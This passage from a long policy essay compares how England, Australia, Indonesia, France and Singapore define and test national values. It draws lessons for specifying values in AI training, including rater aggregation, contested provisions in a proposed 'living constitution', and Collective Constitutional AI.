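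Books for younger children tended to be simpler and more patriotic. *God Bless the Queen*, written for primary schools, describes the late Queen as a "great source of wisdom" and gives a rosy account of the Empire. Although the monarchy isn't on the official list, Revell and Bryan found that materials often treated British values as support for the royal family or as a fondness for old-fashioned pastimes. Many writers evidently found "British" easier to illustrate than the four abstract values on the list.

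Revell and Bryan are critics of the policy, and they didn't count how many resources fell into each category, so their work is an informed reading of the materials rather than a survey. Their main finding is that the people who wrote the resources aimed to comply with Ofsted and the law. Revell and Bryan came across nothing that invited pupils to question whether the values were legitimate.

Studies of teachers reached similar conclusions. In *To promote, or not to promote fundamental British values?* (2017), Elton-Chalcraft and colleagues argue that most trainee teachers did not notice the phrase's implications for race and belonging because they had so little chance to discuss it. Carol Vincent's *Tea and the Queen?* (2019), a study of how schools carried out the policy, describes many of them repackaging things they already did, such as presenting a long-standing school council as evidence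 of democracy. In 2015 the Association of Teachers and Lecturers, a teaching union, passed a motion calling the government's approach "ill-considered, ill-defined and counterproductive".

None of this evidence shows whether pupils hold the values. Displays about tolerance and mapped lesson plans show only that teachers covered the topic. Someone would also have to find out what pupils think, and whether they act on it when a classmate says something they find offensive. The government's own evidence was also indirect. When it defended its counter-extremism policy in 2016, it cited a survey in which 83% of school leaders were confident about how to implement the Prevent duty, the separate legal duty to stop people being drawn into terrorism.

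### A proposal to reword the list

*The Ties that Bind*, a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee on citizenship, recommended that the government stop referring to "fundamental British values" and refer instead to the "shared values of British citizenship". It kept democracy, the rule of law and individual liberty, but proposed replacing mutual respect and tolerance of different faiths and beliefs with "respect for the inherent worth and autonomy of every person".

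This would have made the last value much broader. The Lords' version clearly covers contempt for disabled people, while a strict reader might think the official wording doesn't, because it mentions only faith and belief. It would also have been fairer, but probably harder for inspectors to apply. "Autonomy" would have raised difficulties when, for example, parents want a religious upbringing for a teenage child who doesn't want one.

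The government did not adopt the new wording, and Ofsted's 2026 toolkit still has the old list, in two versions. One passage refers to "mutual respect and tolerance of those with different faiths and beliefs", and another to "mutual respect for and tolerance of" them. The first could mean respect between all people, while the second limits it to respect for people of other faiths. Ofsted may not have intended a difference. In practice, other rules cover much of what the narrower wording leaves out, because inspectors separately consider whether pupils respect the characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, which include sex, race and disability.

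### The rules in 2026

The values are now a small part of an inspection. Ofsted's toolkit lists them as one of twelve factors under "personal development and wellbeing", alongside healthy eating and careers advice. One condition for reaching the "expected standard" is that pupils learn to understand and respect the British values, cultural diversity and the characteristics that the Equality Act protects. The values don't appear in the descriptions of the two higher grades, "strong" and "exceptional".

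Inspectors gather evidence mainly by talking to people and watching the school at work, and Ofsted tells schools not to write documents specially for inspectors. Schools therefore have less reason to produce compliance paperwork, though some may still feel safer having it. The Key's *How to promote British values across your school*, an advice page for school leaders, offers a downloadable list of questions for reviewing a school's approach.

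For most schools, Ofsted writes only briefly about British values. In a routine 2026 report, it noted that the school "develops pupils' understanding of fundamental British values", in a section that also covered water and rail safety.

Defenders of the policy could fairly say that this is how it should work. The duty sets a minimum standard, most schools comfortably exceed it, and inspectors need to write at length only about those that don't. The Education Committee, which criticised Ofsted, still called the values "universal and deserving of support" and asked only that inspectors use common sense. Under official advice on Prevent, schools should also remain places where pupils can debate controversial issues. Even among the 35 schools in the first surprise inspections, many of them chosen because of concerns, inspectors found only 11 to be failing to prepare pupils for life in Britain.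 If Vincent is right that schools largely repackaged existing work, the duty required little that they weren't already doing.

A minimum standard can also catch serious cases. In late 2015 inspectors visited three unregistered schools in Birmingham, with 94 children between them, and found misogynistic, homophobic and antisemitic texts. People can see the problem with those texts without a definition of mutual respect. But inspectors also found a blocked fire escape and staff without proper checks, and running an unregistered school is illegal, so the authorities could have closed all three without mentioning British values.

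These rules may not last long. Ofsted's *Inspection materials updated ahead of September 2026* describes the current toolkit as the result of its first annual update. But in October, Lucy Powell, the education secretary, asked Ofsted to go "back to the drawing board" on inspections (Roberts, 2026, *Is Ofsted on the brink and is there a way back?*). The chief inspector, Sir Martyn Oliver, has since said that some reforms could come "really quickly" and others next September (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*).

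### Bristol Brunel Academy

The most prominent recent case began when Bristol Brunel Academy postponed a visit by Damien Egan, a Jewish Labour MP and member of Labour Friends of Israel. He was due to speak to pupils in September 2025 about democracy and his job. Local campaigners and some staff who belonged to a teaching union had opposed the visit. The school gave safety as its reason for the postponement, having learned of a planned pro-Palestinian protest.

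When the story became national news in January 2026, Steve Reed, the communities secretary, said that the school had "banned" Egan and called this antisemitism, according to Fishponds Voice's *Inspectors find no evidence of political bias at school after MP visit*. Oliver was concerned that the school "may have been intimidated". Ofsted inspected the school on 15 and 16 January. *Inside the Ofsted decision to inspect Bristol Brunel Academy* (Lucas, 2026) later reported that the officials who ordered the inspection had flagged media coverage of the postponement.

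The inspectors found nothing to substantiate the concerns. Schools Week's *‘No evidence’ of political partiality at school that postponed MP visit* reports that surveys of 135 staff and 143 parents were "overwhelmingly positive", and that inspectors praised teachers for handling contentious issues in a balanced way. In *‘No discrimination is tolerated’ at ‘Diverse and inclusive’ Bristol Brunel Academy*, the Cabot Learning Federation, the trust that runs the school, quotes the inspectors as crediting staff and pupils with a "deep understanding of fundamental British Values".

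The inspectors may well be right about the school. They talked to pupils as well as adults, and an independent inquiry later found no evidence of antisemitism, according to Bristol Brunel Academy's own press release, *Independent inquiry finds ‘no evidence of antisemitism’ at Bristol school* (2026). But two days is a short time to establish that hundreds of teenagers deeply understand the rule of law.

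The inspectors also did not rule on the decision to postpone the visit, which they described as "not the subject of the inspection", according to the BBC's *'No evidence of bias' at school that delayed MP visit*. They recorded the school's explanation and noted that Egan had visited four of the trust's other schools. They told leaders to keep their approach to visitors and events under review, Winson reports in *Ofsted rejects concerns of "insufficient observance of political impartiality" at Bristol school*.

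So nobody applying the list has ruled on whether the postponement was compatible with it. The values support more than one side. Democracy seems to favour letting pupils meet their elected representative, while individual liberty protects the people who wanted to protest outside. Mutual respect supports Egan, but also staff who objected to his politics and not his religion, if that was their reason. The head teacher had to weigh all this against the safety of children at the gate. Another head facing the same choice could not learn from the inspection whether to postpone, only that Bristol Brunel is a good school.

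### From inspection reports to training labels

A developer training a model on Ofsted's experience would face the same problem. Training a reward model takes thousands of verdicts on individual answers, but an inspection usually gives one verdict on a whole school. A verdict such as "Pupils understand fundamental British values" doesn't identify which lesson helped or which remark by a teacher went too far. The disputed decisions would be the most informative examples, but the Bristol inspectors had good practical reasons to avoid the ones they faced.

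The narrow findings are more usable. Two inspectors could check a finding such as "This school teaches nothing about other faiths" against a timetable, and they would probably agree, as the raters in the EUDAIMONIA study mostly did. A state could therefore get reasonably reliable labels by listing things a model must not do, such as insulting believers or helping somebody rig an election. The list would set a minimum standard like Ofsted's and leave most political and religious questions open.

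If the state wanted developers to actively promote the values instead, it should expect them to behave like the schools. Training a model to mention democracy often is as easy as putting up a display, and a hurried regulator might accept either. Choosing cases from the headlines, as Ofsted did in Bristol, would also distort the labels, because raters would see many answers about whichever group was in the news and few about anyone else.

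Consistency is much easier to test with chatbot answers than with schools. Sending a second team of inspectors into a school is expensive and disruptive, which may be why there is so little evidence about how consistent inspectors are. Fifty people can independently read the same chatbot answer in an afternoon. A government could find out in a week, before training a model, how often its citizens agree about what the list of values requires.

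## How have other states tested people and organisations for national values?

Ofsted looks for British values in whole schools. Other governments have tested individuals, or required organisations to sign up to the nation's values, with citizenship, jobs or public money at stake. Officials in Australia, Indonesia and France tried to measure different things. People can recite a value without believing in it, and they don't always act on the values they believe in. They also act on values they have never thought about, as most do when they leave a neighbour's place of worship in peace.

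### Australia: five questions with known answers

Most adults who apply for Australian citizenship have to pass a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Since 15 November 2020, five of these have been about "Australian values". Applicants must get all five right and score at least 75% overall, according to AAP's *Coalition's citizenship test claim misleads*. A pass is supposed to show, among other things, "an understanding and commitment to Australian values based on freedom, respect and equality", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Citizenship interview and test*.

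Applicants can study everything in advance. The government publishes a free booklet, *Our Common Bond*, with a section marked as testable and 20 practice questions. The Department of Home Affairs says on its online practice test that the real questions will be different but will all come from the booklet. One practice question is about whether people may encourage violence against someone who has insulted them, and an applicant who approves of such violence could still work out the approved answer.

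A right answer is therefore decent evidence that the applicant understands the official position, but very weak evidence of commitment to it, since someone who despises equality can still pass. The test is also only in English, so an applicant who has treated people as equals all her life can fail because she misread a question.

Pass rates fell after the change. The Department of Home Affairs' *Freedom of Information Request FA 20/05/00442* lists 125,897 passes in 143,903 tests in 2018–19 (87%), and 123,848 in 146,717 over the next ten months (84%). AAP gives a pass rate of 68% for 2021. IANS's *Fail rates for Australian citizenship test surge* reports that 35% of 288,603 people failed between May 2022 and August 2023, compared with 21% of tests from 2017 to 2021. The earlier period includes about a year of the new test, so this comparison understates the change. But the department's figures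 count attempts, and it notes that most applicants who fail later pass, so the share of people who never pass must be much lower than 35%.

The fall doesn't show that applicants' values got worse. Suppose an applicant has a 93% chance of getting any one question right, independently of the others. Under the old rule, which required 15 out of 20, she would pass more than 99% of the time. Her chance of getting all five values questions right is only

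0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70

which is close to the actual pass rate in 2021. The stricter marking could account for most of the drop, although the mix of applicants may also have changed.

An applicant who fails can usually try again, and can ask a tribunal to review a refusal of citizenship. A computer also marks every applicant's test the same way, so there is no disagreement between raters. New citizens will at least have read what the government expects of them. But the department gets this consistency by using only questions with one approved answer, a format poorly suited to disputes like the one about the preacher and the mosque.

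### Indonesia: a test of belief

The preamble to Indonesia's 1945 constitution sets out the five principles of Pancasila, the country's official values: belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation, and social justice. Recruits to the civil service answer questions about the nation and its values, much as applicants for Australian citizenship do.

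In 2021 officials gave a more ambitious test to the staff of Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK), which investigates corrupt politicians and officials. A 2019 law had made KPK employees part of the civil service, and a KPK regulation made passing a "national insight test" a condition of the transfer. The state civil service agency, BKN, was responsible for running it. BKN argued in *Siaran Pers Badan Kepegawaiaan Negara Mengenai Pelaksanaan Asesmen Tes Wawasan Kebangsaan* (2021) that a knowledge test was suitable for recruits, but that people already in senior posts needed one that could measure their level of belief and involvement in national life.

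The general conditions, which were public, required employees to be loyal to Pancasila, the constitution, the unitary state and the lawful government, to stay out of banned organisations, and to have integrity and good morals. The assessors looked at integrity, neutrality and "anti-radicalism".

Even the official definitions of anti-radicalism differed. On 5 May, KPK's *Pengumuman Hasil Asesmen Tes Wawasan Kebangsaan* (2021) defined it as including tolerance and the absence of dangerous "conservative" or liberal principles. BKN's version came three days later, after the assessors had already decided who had passed, and left out tolerance and conservatism but kept dangerous liberalism. A devout employee with very traditional views might fail under the first wording and pass under the second.

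The assessment had three stages. Employees completed the army psychology service's written questionnaire. The state intelligence and counter-terrorism agencies then checked their backgrounds, and finally interviewers from military intelligence and the counter-terrorism agency questioned them. The interviews caused most of the complaints. Women told Komnas Perempuan, the national commission on violence against women, that interviewers had asked about their marital status, reasons for divorce, clothing and sex lives. One examiner reportedly invited an employee to become a second wife. Komnas Perempuan's *Urgensi Perspektif Hak Asasi Perempuan dalam Pengujian Calon Aparatur Sipil Negara* (2021) attributes this partly to the lack of guidelines limiting the questions, which interviewers could improvise. The number of interviewers also varied.

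Of the 1,349 employees who took the whole assessment, 1,274 passed and 75 failed. KPK's total of 1,351 includes two people who missed the interview. KPK later offered 24 of the 75 a second chance through training, and 57 people eventually lost their posts. The Jakarta Post's *Komnas HAM finds KPK civics test marred by rights violations* (2021) puts that last number at 51, presumably because 51 people were not offered a second chance.

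When disloyalty is rare, even a good test fails many loyal people, so most of the 5.6% who failed may have been loyal. If 13 of the 1,349 employees were disloyal, and the assessors failed 90% of disloyal employees and 5% of loyal ones, they would fail about 12 disloyal people and 67 loyal ones. That total of 79 is close to the real number of failures, and 85% of those people would be loyal. Nobody knows the true error rates. BKN could have estimated how consistent the assessors were by having a second panel independently mark its video and audio recordings of the assessment, but it doesn't seem to have published any such comparison. The assessors settled results together in a meeting, which BKN presented as a safeguard because no single assessor could decide the outcome. The meeting does limit the power of one biased assessor, but it also hides how far the assessors disagreed beforehand.

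### Many places to complain, and no second marking

Indonesia's ombudsman found maladministration at every stage of the testing process. According to Ombudsman RI (2021), BKN, the civil service agency, had no measuring instrument or assessors of its own for this test, and only observed while military, intelligence and counter-terrorism bodies did the work. Two officials signed the minutes of a meeting they had not attended about the regulation of KPK, the anti-corruption commission. The ombudsman wanted KPK to give all 75 employees civil servant status by 30 October 2021. President Joko Widodo had said in May that the results should not automatically be grounds for dismissal.

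The national human rights commission, Komnas HAM, was harsher. It found 11 human rights violations, according to Tempo's *Komnas HAM Asks President Jokowi to Take Over TWK Process* (2021), and The Jakarta Post quotes the commission's report as describing "baseless stigmatization". Komnas HAM concluded that the test was used to get rid of particular employees, including members of the staff union. KPK's leaders rejected the criticism. In VOI's *KPK Objects To Follow Up On Ombudsman Findings*, deputy chairman Nurul Ghufron denied that anyone had slipped the test into the regulation and argued that dismissals were a matter for the administrative court, not the ombudsman.

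In August 2021, the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the 2019 law by the director of a campaign group, KPK Watch Indonesia. It held that the law was not discriminatory because it applied to all KPK employees, and that some of them failing a test did not make it unconstitutional. Four of the nine justices added that the transfer to the civil service was a right the state had to fulfil, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *KPK Employees' Status Change Not Discriminatory* (2021).

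The employees and their supporters could complain to several bodies, but none of these re-marked anyone's answers. To argue that a particular answer showed no disloyalty, an employee first needed to know which answer had counted against him. In November 2021 the Central Information Commission, which settles disputes about access to official documents, ruled that BKN could withhold the written questions and the interview guide. The commission rejected BKN's argument based on the state intelligence law, but accepted that premature disclosure could seriously harm policy-making, according to a BKN press release (2021).

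The former employees kept seeking their own test results. On 23 February 2026 the Information Commission ordered BKN to release them to the applicants once the ruling became final, with other people's private details blacked out. VOI's *KPK Questions Former Employee to Return to Work After Winning KIP Case* reports that the commission criticised BKN for classifying the information without first properly understanding it. The dismissed staff want their jobs back and say that since 2021 they have been suspected of rejecting Pancasila.

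The test got 1,274 people into the civil service within a few months. It may also have identified somebody who was a risk, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Nor does passing prove that an employee held the values, since they could have guessed what an intelligence officer wanted to hear and said it.

### France: a signature and a rule about conduct

Under a law of August 2021, French associations, the non-profit bodies that run much of the country's sport, culture and social work, must sign a "republican commitment contract" if they want a public subsidy. The government published the text in a decree that December. The contract's seven commitments cover respect for the law, freedom of conscience, members' freedom to leave, equality and non-discrimination, fraternity and the prevention of violence, human dignity, and respect for the symbols of the Republic.

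Associations sign the contract as part of a grant application. Because every applicant must sign, a signature is almost no evidence that an association holds the values. Associations must also tell their members about the contract, for instance by putting it on a wall, as some English schools do with British values.

If an association breaks the contract, the public body that paid the grant must withdraw it after giving the association a chance to respond, and can reclaim money. The association can challenge the decision in an administrative court. The Constitutional Council accepted this arrangement in 2021, on condition that the public body does not reclaim money for the period before the breach.

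The decree also addresses failure to act, an issue that divided investigators in Birmingham, where Peter Clarke counted people who had failed to challenge extremist views. A French association is responsible for what its members do as members, or in direct connection with its activities, if its leaders knew about it and did not take the necessary steps within their power. Officials and judges still have to decide which steps were necessary, but they can look for evidence of what the leaders knew and did.

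The first commitment has caused the most trouble. It bars associations from undertaking or encouraging action that is manifestly illegal, violent or likely to cause serious public disorder. Civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly and peacefully for a political purpose, so a literal reader could say that it breaches the contract by definition. Another could reply that a workshop about civil disobedience is discussion, protected by freedom of expression.

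In 2022, the climate group Alternatiba included a workshop on civil disobedience in a festival in Poitiers that local authorities had subsidised. The prefect, who represents the central government in the area, wanted the authorities to take back the money. They refused, and he went to the administrative court. In November 2023 it rejected his case and found no breach of the contract. Earlier that year the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had turned down a general challenge to the decree, so the contract stayed in force.

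The Poitiers judgment concerns one workshop and doesn't bind other courts. It would not necessarily protect an association that organised an illegal blockade, or one that gave people a date and a place to join it. Still, the English and Indonesian tests failed to produce a ruling like it. A prefect and a city read the same text differently, both could argue their case in public, and a court ruled on the disputed event itself. The contract has also given officials a published ground for withdrawing money. The harm it does is harder to measure, because an association that drops a workshop to protect its grant never appears in court.

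### Publish the test or keep it secret?

A state that tests for national values must choose between publishing the test, which lets people rehearse their answers, and keeping it secret, which stops them from properly contesting the results. Australia lets people rehearse, and its test has become an exam on a booklet. Indonesia kept its questions secret, and employees lost their careers without being able to show that an assessor had made a mistake. Secrecy did not guarantee honest answers either, because people who expect a loyalty test are careful about what they say even when they don't know the questions.

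As a compromise, examiners can publish the criteria and old questions, keep the next set confidential, and afterwards show each candidate which answers lost marks and why. An independent reviewer can see the rest. BKN could have done most of this in 2021 without publishing details of any employee's private life. However, new questions about the same list of values soon become predictable. Once candidates know that the approved answer is always the tolerant one, they can pass a question they have never seen, and a developer can train a model on such questions far more thoroughly than any applicant can study.

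Rehearsal matters much less when the state cares only about conduct. If a French association studies the contract and stops excluding people because of their religion, it has done what the government wanted, whatever its leaders privately think. A state can publish rules about conduct in full and let courts interpret them. But it can't then claim, as Australia and Indonesia both did for their tests, that passing shows commitment to the values.

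## Whose values are left out, and can public participation put them in?

A rule about conduct can suit most of a country and still heavily burden a religious or ethnic minority. In England and Singapore, critics have complained that officials interpret a listed value in ways that count against a faith, that the list reflects the majority's culture, and that calling the values national excludes people. Better wording can resolve some of these complaints, but not those where both sides already accept the same words.

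### Respect for people or for their beliefs?

Evangelical Christians objected early to the duty to promote British values in English schools. Under Ofsted's 2014 handbook, inspectors checked whether a school promoted respect for people of all faiths, "cultures and lifestyles". The Evangelical Alliance, which represents evangelical churches, argued in *Schools and British values* (2014) that some of these perspectives are mutually exclusive and that the state should not compel people to promote ways of life they think wrong.

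Parents and pupils also complained about inspectors' questions. *Examining Ofsted's failures*, a 2017 briefing by the campaign group The Christian Institute, collects their accounts. At Grindon Hall, a Christian school in Sunderland, primary pupils said that inspectors had asked whether they knew any boys or girls who thought they were in the wrong body. Inspectors reportedly asked girls at Orthodox Jewish secondary schools whether they had boyfriends. Ofsted denied that its inspectors had behaved inappropriately, and the chief inspector told MPs that he had investigated thoroughly. But The Christian Institute says its freedom of information request revealed that nobody had interviewed the parents, pupils or staff who complained.

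The government responded by narrowing the duty. In its November 2014 guidance, the Department for Education told schools that they did not have to promote same-sex marriage, or any belief that conflicted with their own. But they did have to promote "respect for other people", including people whose way of life they would not choose. A Christian school could therefore still teach that marriage is between a man and a woman, so long as it didn't encourage contempt for gay couples.

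The guidance made the standard more precise, because a rater can usually tell an insult to believers from a criticism of their doctrine. But it did not settle whether a school may leave a subject out. In 2018 Ofsted inspected Yesodey Hatorah, a north London girls' school for Charedi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, after a complaint from the campaign group Humanists UK. Inspectors questioned girls about sex, and their report criticised the school for removing references to sex from textbooks. The chair of governors accused Ofsted of trying to make faith schools "comply with their agenda or fail", according to the Catholic Herald's *The Ofsted head's latest speech won't allay the concerns of faith schools*. Amanda Spielman, by then chief inspector, said a few schools were increasingly hostile to law and policy that did not suit the most conservative religious groups.

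The school could claim to have followed the guidance, since leaving sex out of a textbook insults nobody. An inspector could reply that girls who learn nothing about relationships are badly prepared to respect people who live differently.

Spielman had also asked inspectors to question young Muslim girls about why they wore the hijab. In a speech in July 2018 she criticised religious groups that expected their preferences to decide what children wear at school. Anjum Peerbacos, a Muslim teacher in London, cited Ofsted's own list in reply in Tes' *Does Ofsted even understand British Values?* (2018). Peerbacos argued that individual liberty let a daughter choose how to observe the hijab, and that mutual respect meant Ofsted should stop interpreting other people's religion. Spielman could have cited the same two values on behalf of a girl under pressure from her family or neighbours, and the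 list doesn't specify whose liberty counts when a child is as young as seven.

### Singapore's attempt at values for every community

In January 1991 Singapore's parliament adopted five Shared Values. The first is "nation before community and society above self". The others are the family as society's basic unit, support and respect for individuals, consensus in place of conflict, and harmony between races and religions. The population was about 75% Chinese, 15% Malay and 7% Indian, according to Hill in *The Religious Factor in Singapore*, so Malay and Indian Singaporeans had reason to ask whose values these were.

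During the 1980s the government had promoted Mandarin and offered school courses in Confucian Ethics. According to Hill, it scrapped its religious courses in 1989 partly out of concern about the effect on non-Chinese Singaporeans. Hill also quotes Lee Hsien Loong, then a minister, as saying that the armed forces had no Malay pilots because a soldier's feelings for the nation might conflict with his feelings for his religion. Lee later led the committee that drafted the Shared Values. "Nation before community" may sound less neutral to a Malay who wants to fly for the air force than to people whose loyalty nobody questions.

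The White Paper that proposed the values added to the worry. Tan, in *Re-engaging Chineseness*, quotes its preference for "government by honourable men (junzi)" over the Western idea that people should be suspicious of government. Junzi is the Confucian term for a person of superior character. Tan argues that this approach would seem to minorities like ethnic domination, and that the growing emphasis on Chinese culture made them uneasy. This is a scholar's judgement rather than survey evidence of Malay or Indian opinion.

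Some members of minorities had reason to welcome a value of religious harmony. In the public debate that preceded the White Paper, a committee member of the Singapore Hindu Centre complained about Christian evangelists who kept ringing people's doorbells. Hinduism Today's *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (1989) reports that Hindus, Buddhists and Catholics all supported the prime minister's call for mutual respect.

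Lee said the national ideology was not Confucianism by another name and was compatible with Singapore's major cultures. His committee asked ethnic and religious groups for feedback, according to Singapore's National Library Board (2004), and left out political values such as democracy. The government later changed the name from "National Ideology" to "Shared Values", according to the National Archives of Singapore's *Our Shared Values*.

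Parliament then reworded two of the five values. "Regard" for the individual became "respect", and "consensus instead of contention" became "consensus not conflict", because some members feared that the original would discourage dissent. Both changes concerned individuals and their freedom to disagree, while "nation before community" stayed as the committee had written it. When Tan, by then a member of parliament, asked in 2012 whether the values were still relevant, the minister described them as ones that "Singaporeans of all races and faiths could subscribe to" (Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, *The relevance of our shared values*).

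### The word "British"

Some critics accept democracy and the rule of law but object to calling them British. Francis Davis, a former government adviser on communities, told the Catholic Herald that Spielman's speech seemed to imply that only Anglicans could be sure of not offending against British values. He said Jews, Catholics and Nonconformists (Protestants outside the Church of England) would recognise this as an old story. Ofsted maintained that promoting the values encourages cohesion and integration. The government kept the name when a House of Lords committee suggested another that year.

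The use of the word "British" is the easiest complaint to fix in a specification. A rater can judge whether an answer respects the rule of law without knowing which country claims it, so a developer could delete the adjective and lose very little. Deleting it might even improve the labels, because writers of school materials often illustrated "British" with the royal family, and a model judge could make the same mistake.

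### When people accept the words but not the verdict

A state can tell whether people disagree about the wording of its values or about how they apply by asking them whether they accept the wording and how they would label a set of answers. If Catholics dislike the phrase "British values" but label the answers as everyone else does, the state only needs to change the title. If Muslim parents and inspectors both endorse individual liberty but label answers about the hijab differently, somebody has to decide those cases, whatever the title. Sometimes a change of wording also changes how people label an answer. A fierce attack on a minister is certainly "contention", but a Singaporean rater might not call it "conflict".

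Ordinary labelling can hide disagreement about particular cases. Suppose 100 raters, 15 of them from one religious minority, each pass or fail the same 1,000 answers. They all agree on 900. The other 100 answers are about religious upbringing, and the 15 minority raters fail all of them while the other 85 raters pass them. The developer keeps the majority's label each time.

| Raters | Match with final label, 900 ordinary answers | Match, 100 answers on religious upbringing | Match, all 1,000 |
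|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (85) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minority (15) | 100% | 0% | 90% |

A 90% match would look healthy in a report to a minister, yet the minority has lost every case that it cared about.

The vote totals alone wouldn't show that the same raters dissented each time. If every rater made a random mistake 15% of the time on those 100 answers, the votes would also split about 85 to 15. But different raters would make the mistakes each time, and the chance of any particular rater dissenting on all 100 would be 0.15¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. A developer who records which rater gave each label can easily tell whether the dissent comes from a consistent community or from random mistakes.

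Keeping every vote doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the same raters chose between pairs of answers and split 85 to 15, the reward model would fit their choices by scoring the majority's answer ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 points higher. Because the developer then optimises the assistant for high scores, the assistant will tend to give the majority's answer nearly every time, rather than giving the minority's answer in 15% of conversations.

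### A constitution that keeps the losing wording

The Danish proposal for a "living constitution" would include such disagreements in the text used to train the model. Beltoft and colleagues want most provisions to be settled, meaning that people have discussed them and nobody seriously objects. Underdetermined provisions are partly left open on purpose, for example on what a model should do when it operates in countries with conflicting laws.

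Any participant can ask for a provision to be marked as contested, but must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it belongs to a constituency and not just scattered individuals, and that it is about values, since evidence could settle a dispute about facts. If a deliberative body agrees, the constitution carries a main wording and at least one minority wording with equal standing, and records who proposed each and why. The same body drafts every wording because Beltoft and colleagues expect that a separate group would write the minority versions less well. The body regularly reviews contested provisions and can make a minority wording the main one.

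The closest precedent is the dissenting opinion in a constitutional court, which later judges sometimes adopt. Keeping a record of the losing texts also lets outsiders check whether the same community loses at every revision.

Charedi parents would have a good case for classing sex education as contested. Their disagreement is long-standing, they share it as a community, and no study could prove them wrong about modesty. However, the proposal treats commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start, and both sides can cite such rights. The parents can cite freedom of religion, and their opponents can cite the girls' rights to education and equality. Whoever classifies the provision therefore decides much of the dispute. The parents would also need the deliberative body's consent before their dissent could appear.

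Beltoft and colleagues suggest that, on contested provisions, a model could present the range of reasonable positions, refer the matter to a person, or follow the main wording by default while letting particular users switch to a minority one. Under the last option, a Charedi school could run the assistant on the minority wording while the school next door used the main one. This would give the parents much more than a footnote, but it would do nothing for a girl at the school who disagreed with them.

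The first draft could draw on existing sources, such as a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust near the top of their values. A popularity ranking has the same weakness as a majority label, so the later stages would have to bring minorities in. Beltoft and colleagues concede that the wider public's contributions would mostly be advisory, and that a deliberative body could ignore them while boasting that the public took part.

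### What a simulation can show

Public participation could also let people acting in bad faith take over the document. Beltoft and colleagues tested this danger with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple agents act according to fixed probabilities. The model has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee members are developers, whom the researchers assume to be honest, and the other half are citizens chosen by lot.

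Citizens propose 20 provisions in each of 100 rounds. Every provision is secretly labeled harmful or not harmful. Honest committee members vote correctly 85% of the time, while bad-faith members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time. A provision needs half the votes to pass.

If half of all citizens act in bad faith, then on average so do half the citizens on the committee. That leaves 75% of the committee acting in good faith. A harmful provision can expect

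37.5 × 0.15 + 12.5 × 0.95 = 17.5 votes

which is well short of 25. The simulation bears this out. Beltoft and colleagues counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When attackers proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% of citizens in bad faith. When attackers instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%.

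Flooding is still the bigger worry for minorities. False claims used up the committee's limited time, so it granted only 46% of genuine claims of disagreement, averaged across all levels of bad faith. Even with no bad actors, it granted only 82%.

The developers also provide much of the protection against harmful provisions. In runs where at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, committees without developers typically adopted almost nothing but harmful provisions, while committees with 75% developers adopted almost no harmful ones. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that including developers leaves citizens with less power.

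A simulation like this can show how a procedure breaks under stated assumptions, for example how many trusted seats it needs or when its queue becomes too long. It can't establish that real developers deserve that trust. It also gives every provision a correct label that honest people usually recognise, which assumes away the hardest part of the problem. Nobody has such a label for hijabs in primary schools, and a Charedi parent who votes against the majority is not acting in bad faith. The simulated citizens don't belong to separate communities, so the results don't show whether a small community would get its dissent into the text.

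### Asking people for principles and reasons

The best-known experiment with real people is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants proposed principles and then voted on a subset of them. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution.

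The organisers' software sorted participants into two groups by similarity of opinion. To favour principles that both groups supported, the organisers scored each principle by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, rather than simply counting votes. Suppose the groups are equally large and two principles each have 60% support overall. A principle with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while a principle with 60% support in both scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

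This protects a group from principles it strongly dislikes, which a majority vote would not do. But usually neither side's version of a disputed principle reaches the model. The method also protects only groups large enough for the software to detect. A sample of 1,000 Americans would contain at most a handful of strictly Orthodox Jews.

Votes also omit people's reasons. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who complains of "a flurk in my glooben". A rater shown two polite requests for clarification preferred the longer one. A model might infer from this that the rater values more detail, but the rater had written that the shorter reply was a little snarky. Similarly, one rater may fail an answer about the hijab because it ignores pressure on girls, and another because it ignores the family's freedom. The label alone would not show that their reasons conflict.

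Bell and colleagues therefore begin with people's written reasons for preferring one answer to another. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. The researchers keep the principles that best predict which answers people preferred. They do something similar with people's general statements about how AI should behave, and take half of the final constitution from each source. The general statements include concerns that rarely come up when people rate ordinary answers. Words connected with fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements but only 0.7% of the reasons.

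In a survey, 41 of 51 people personally preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from the choices alone. This is encouraging, but the inferred constitution was fairly weak, and a second set of participants who judged the principles individually showed little preference. The final constitution also had only ten principles. For the principles that came from general statements, the researchers selected the groups of statements with the most similar wording, so an unusual concern could easily be left out. Bell and colleagues regard the result as a draft that the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

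Switzerland has tried a discussion of this sort, though not about a model's values. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days agreeing on 20 proposals for AI policy, such as a federal AI office. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people at random. Of the 734 who replied, 177 volunteered. The volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the people who replied overall (49% compared with 44%) and were slightly less right-wing. The organisers partly corrected for this with a weighted draw. Separately, the developers of the Swiss model Apertus surveyed residents about its charter.

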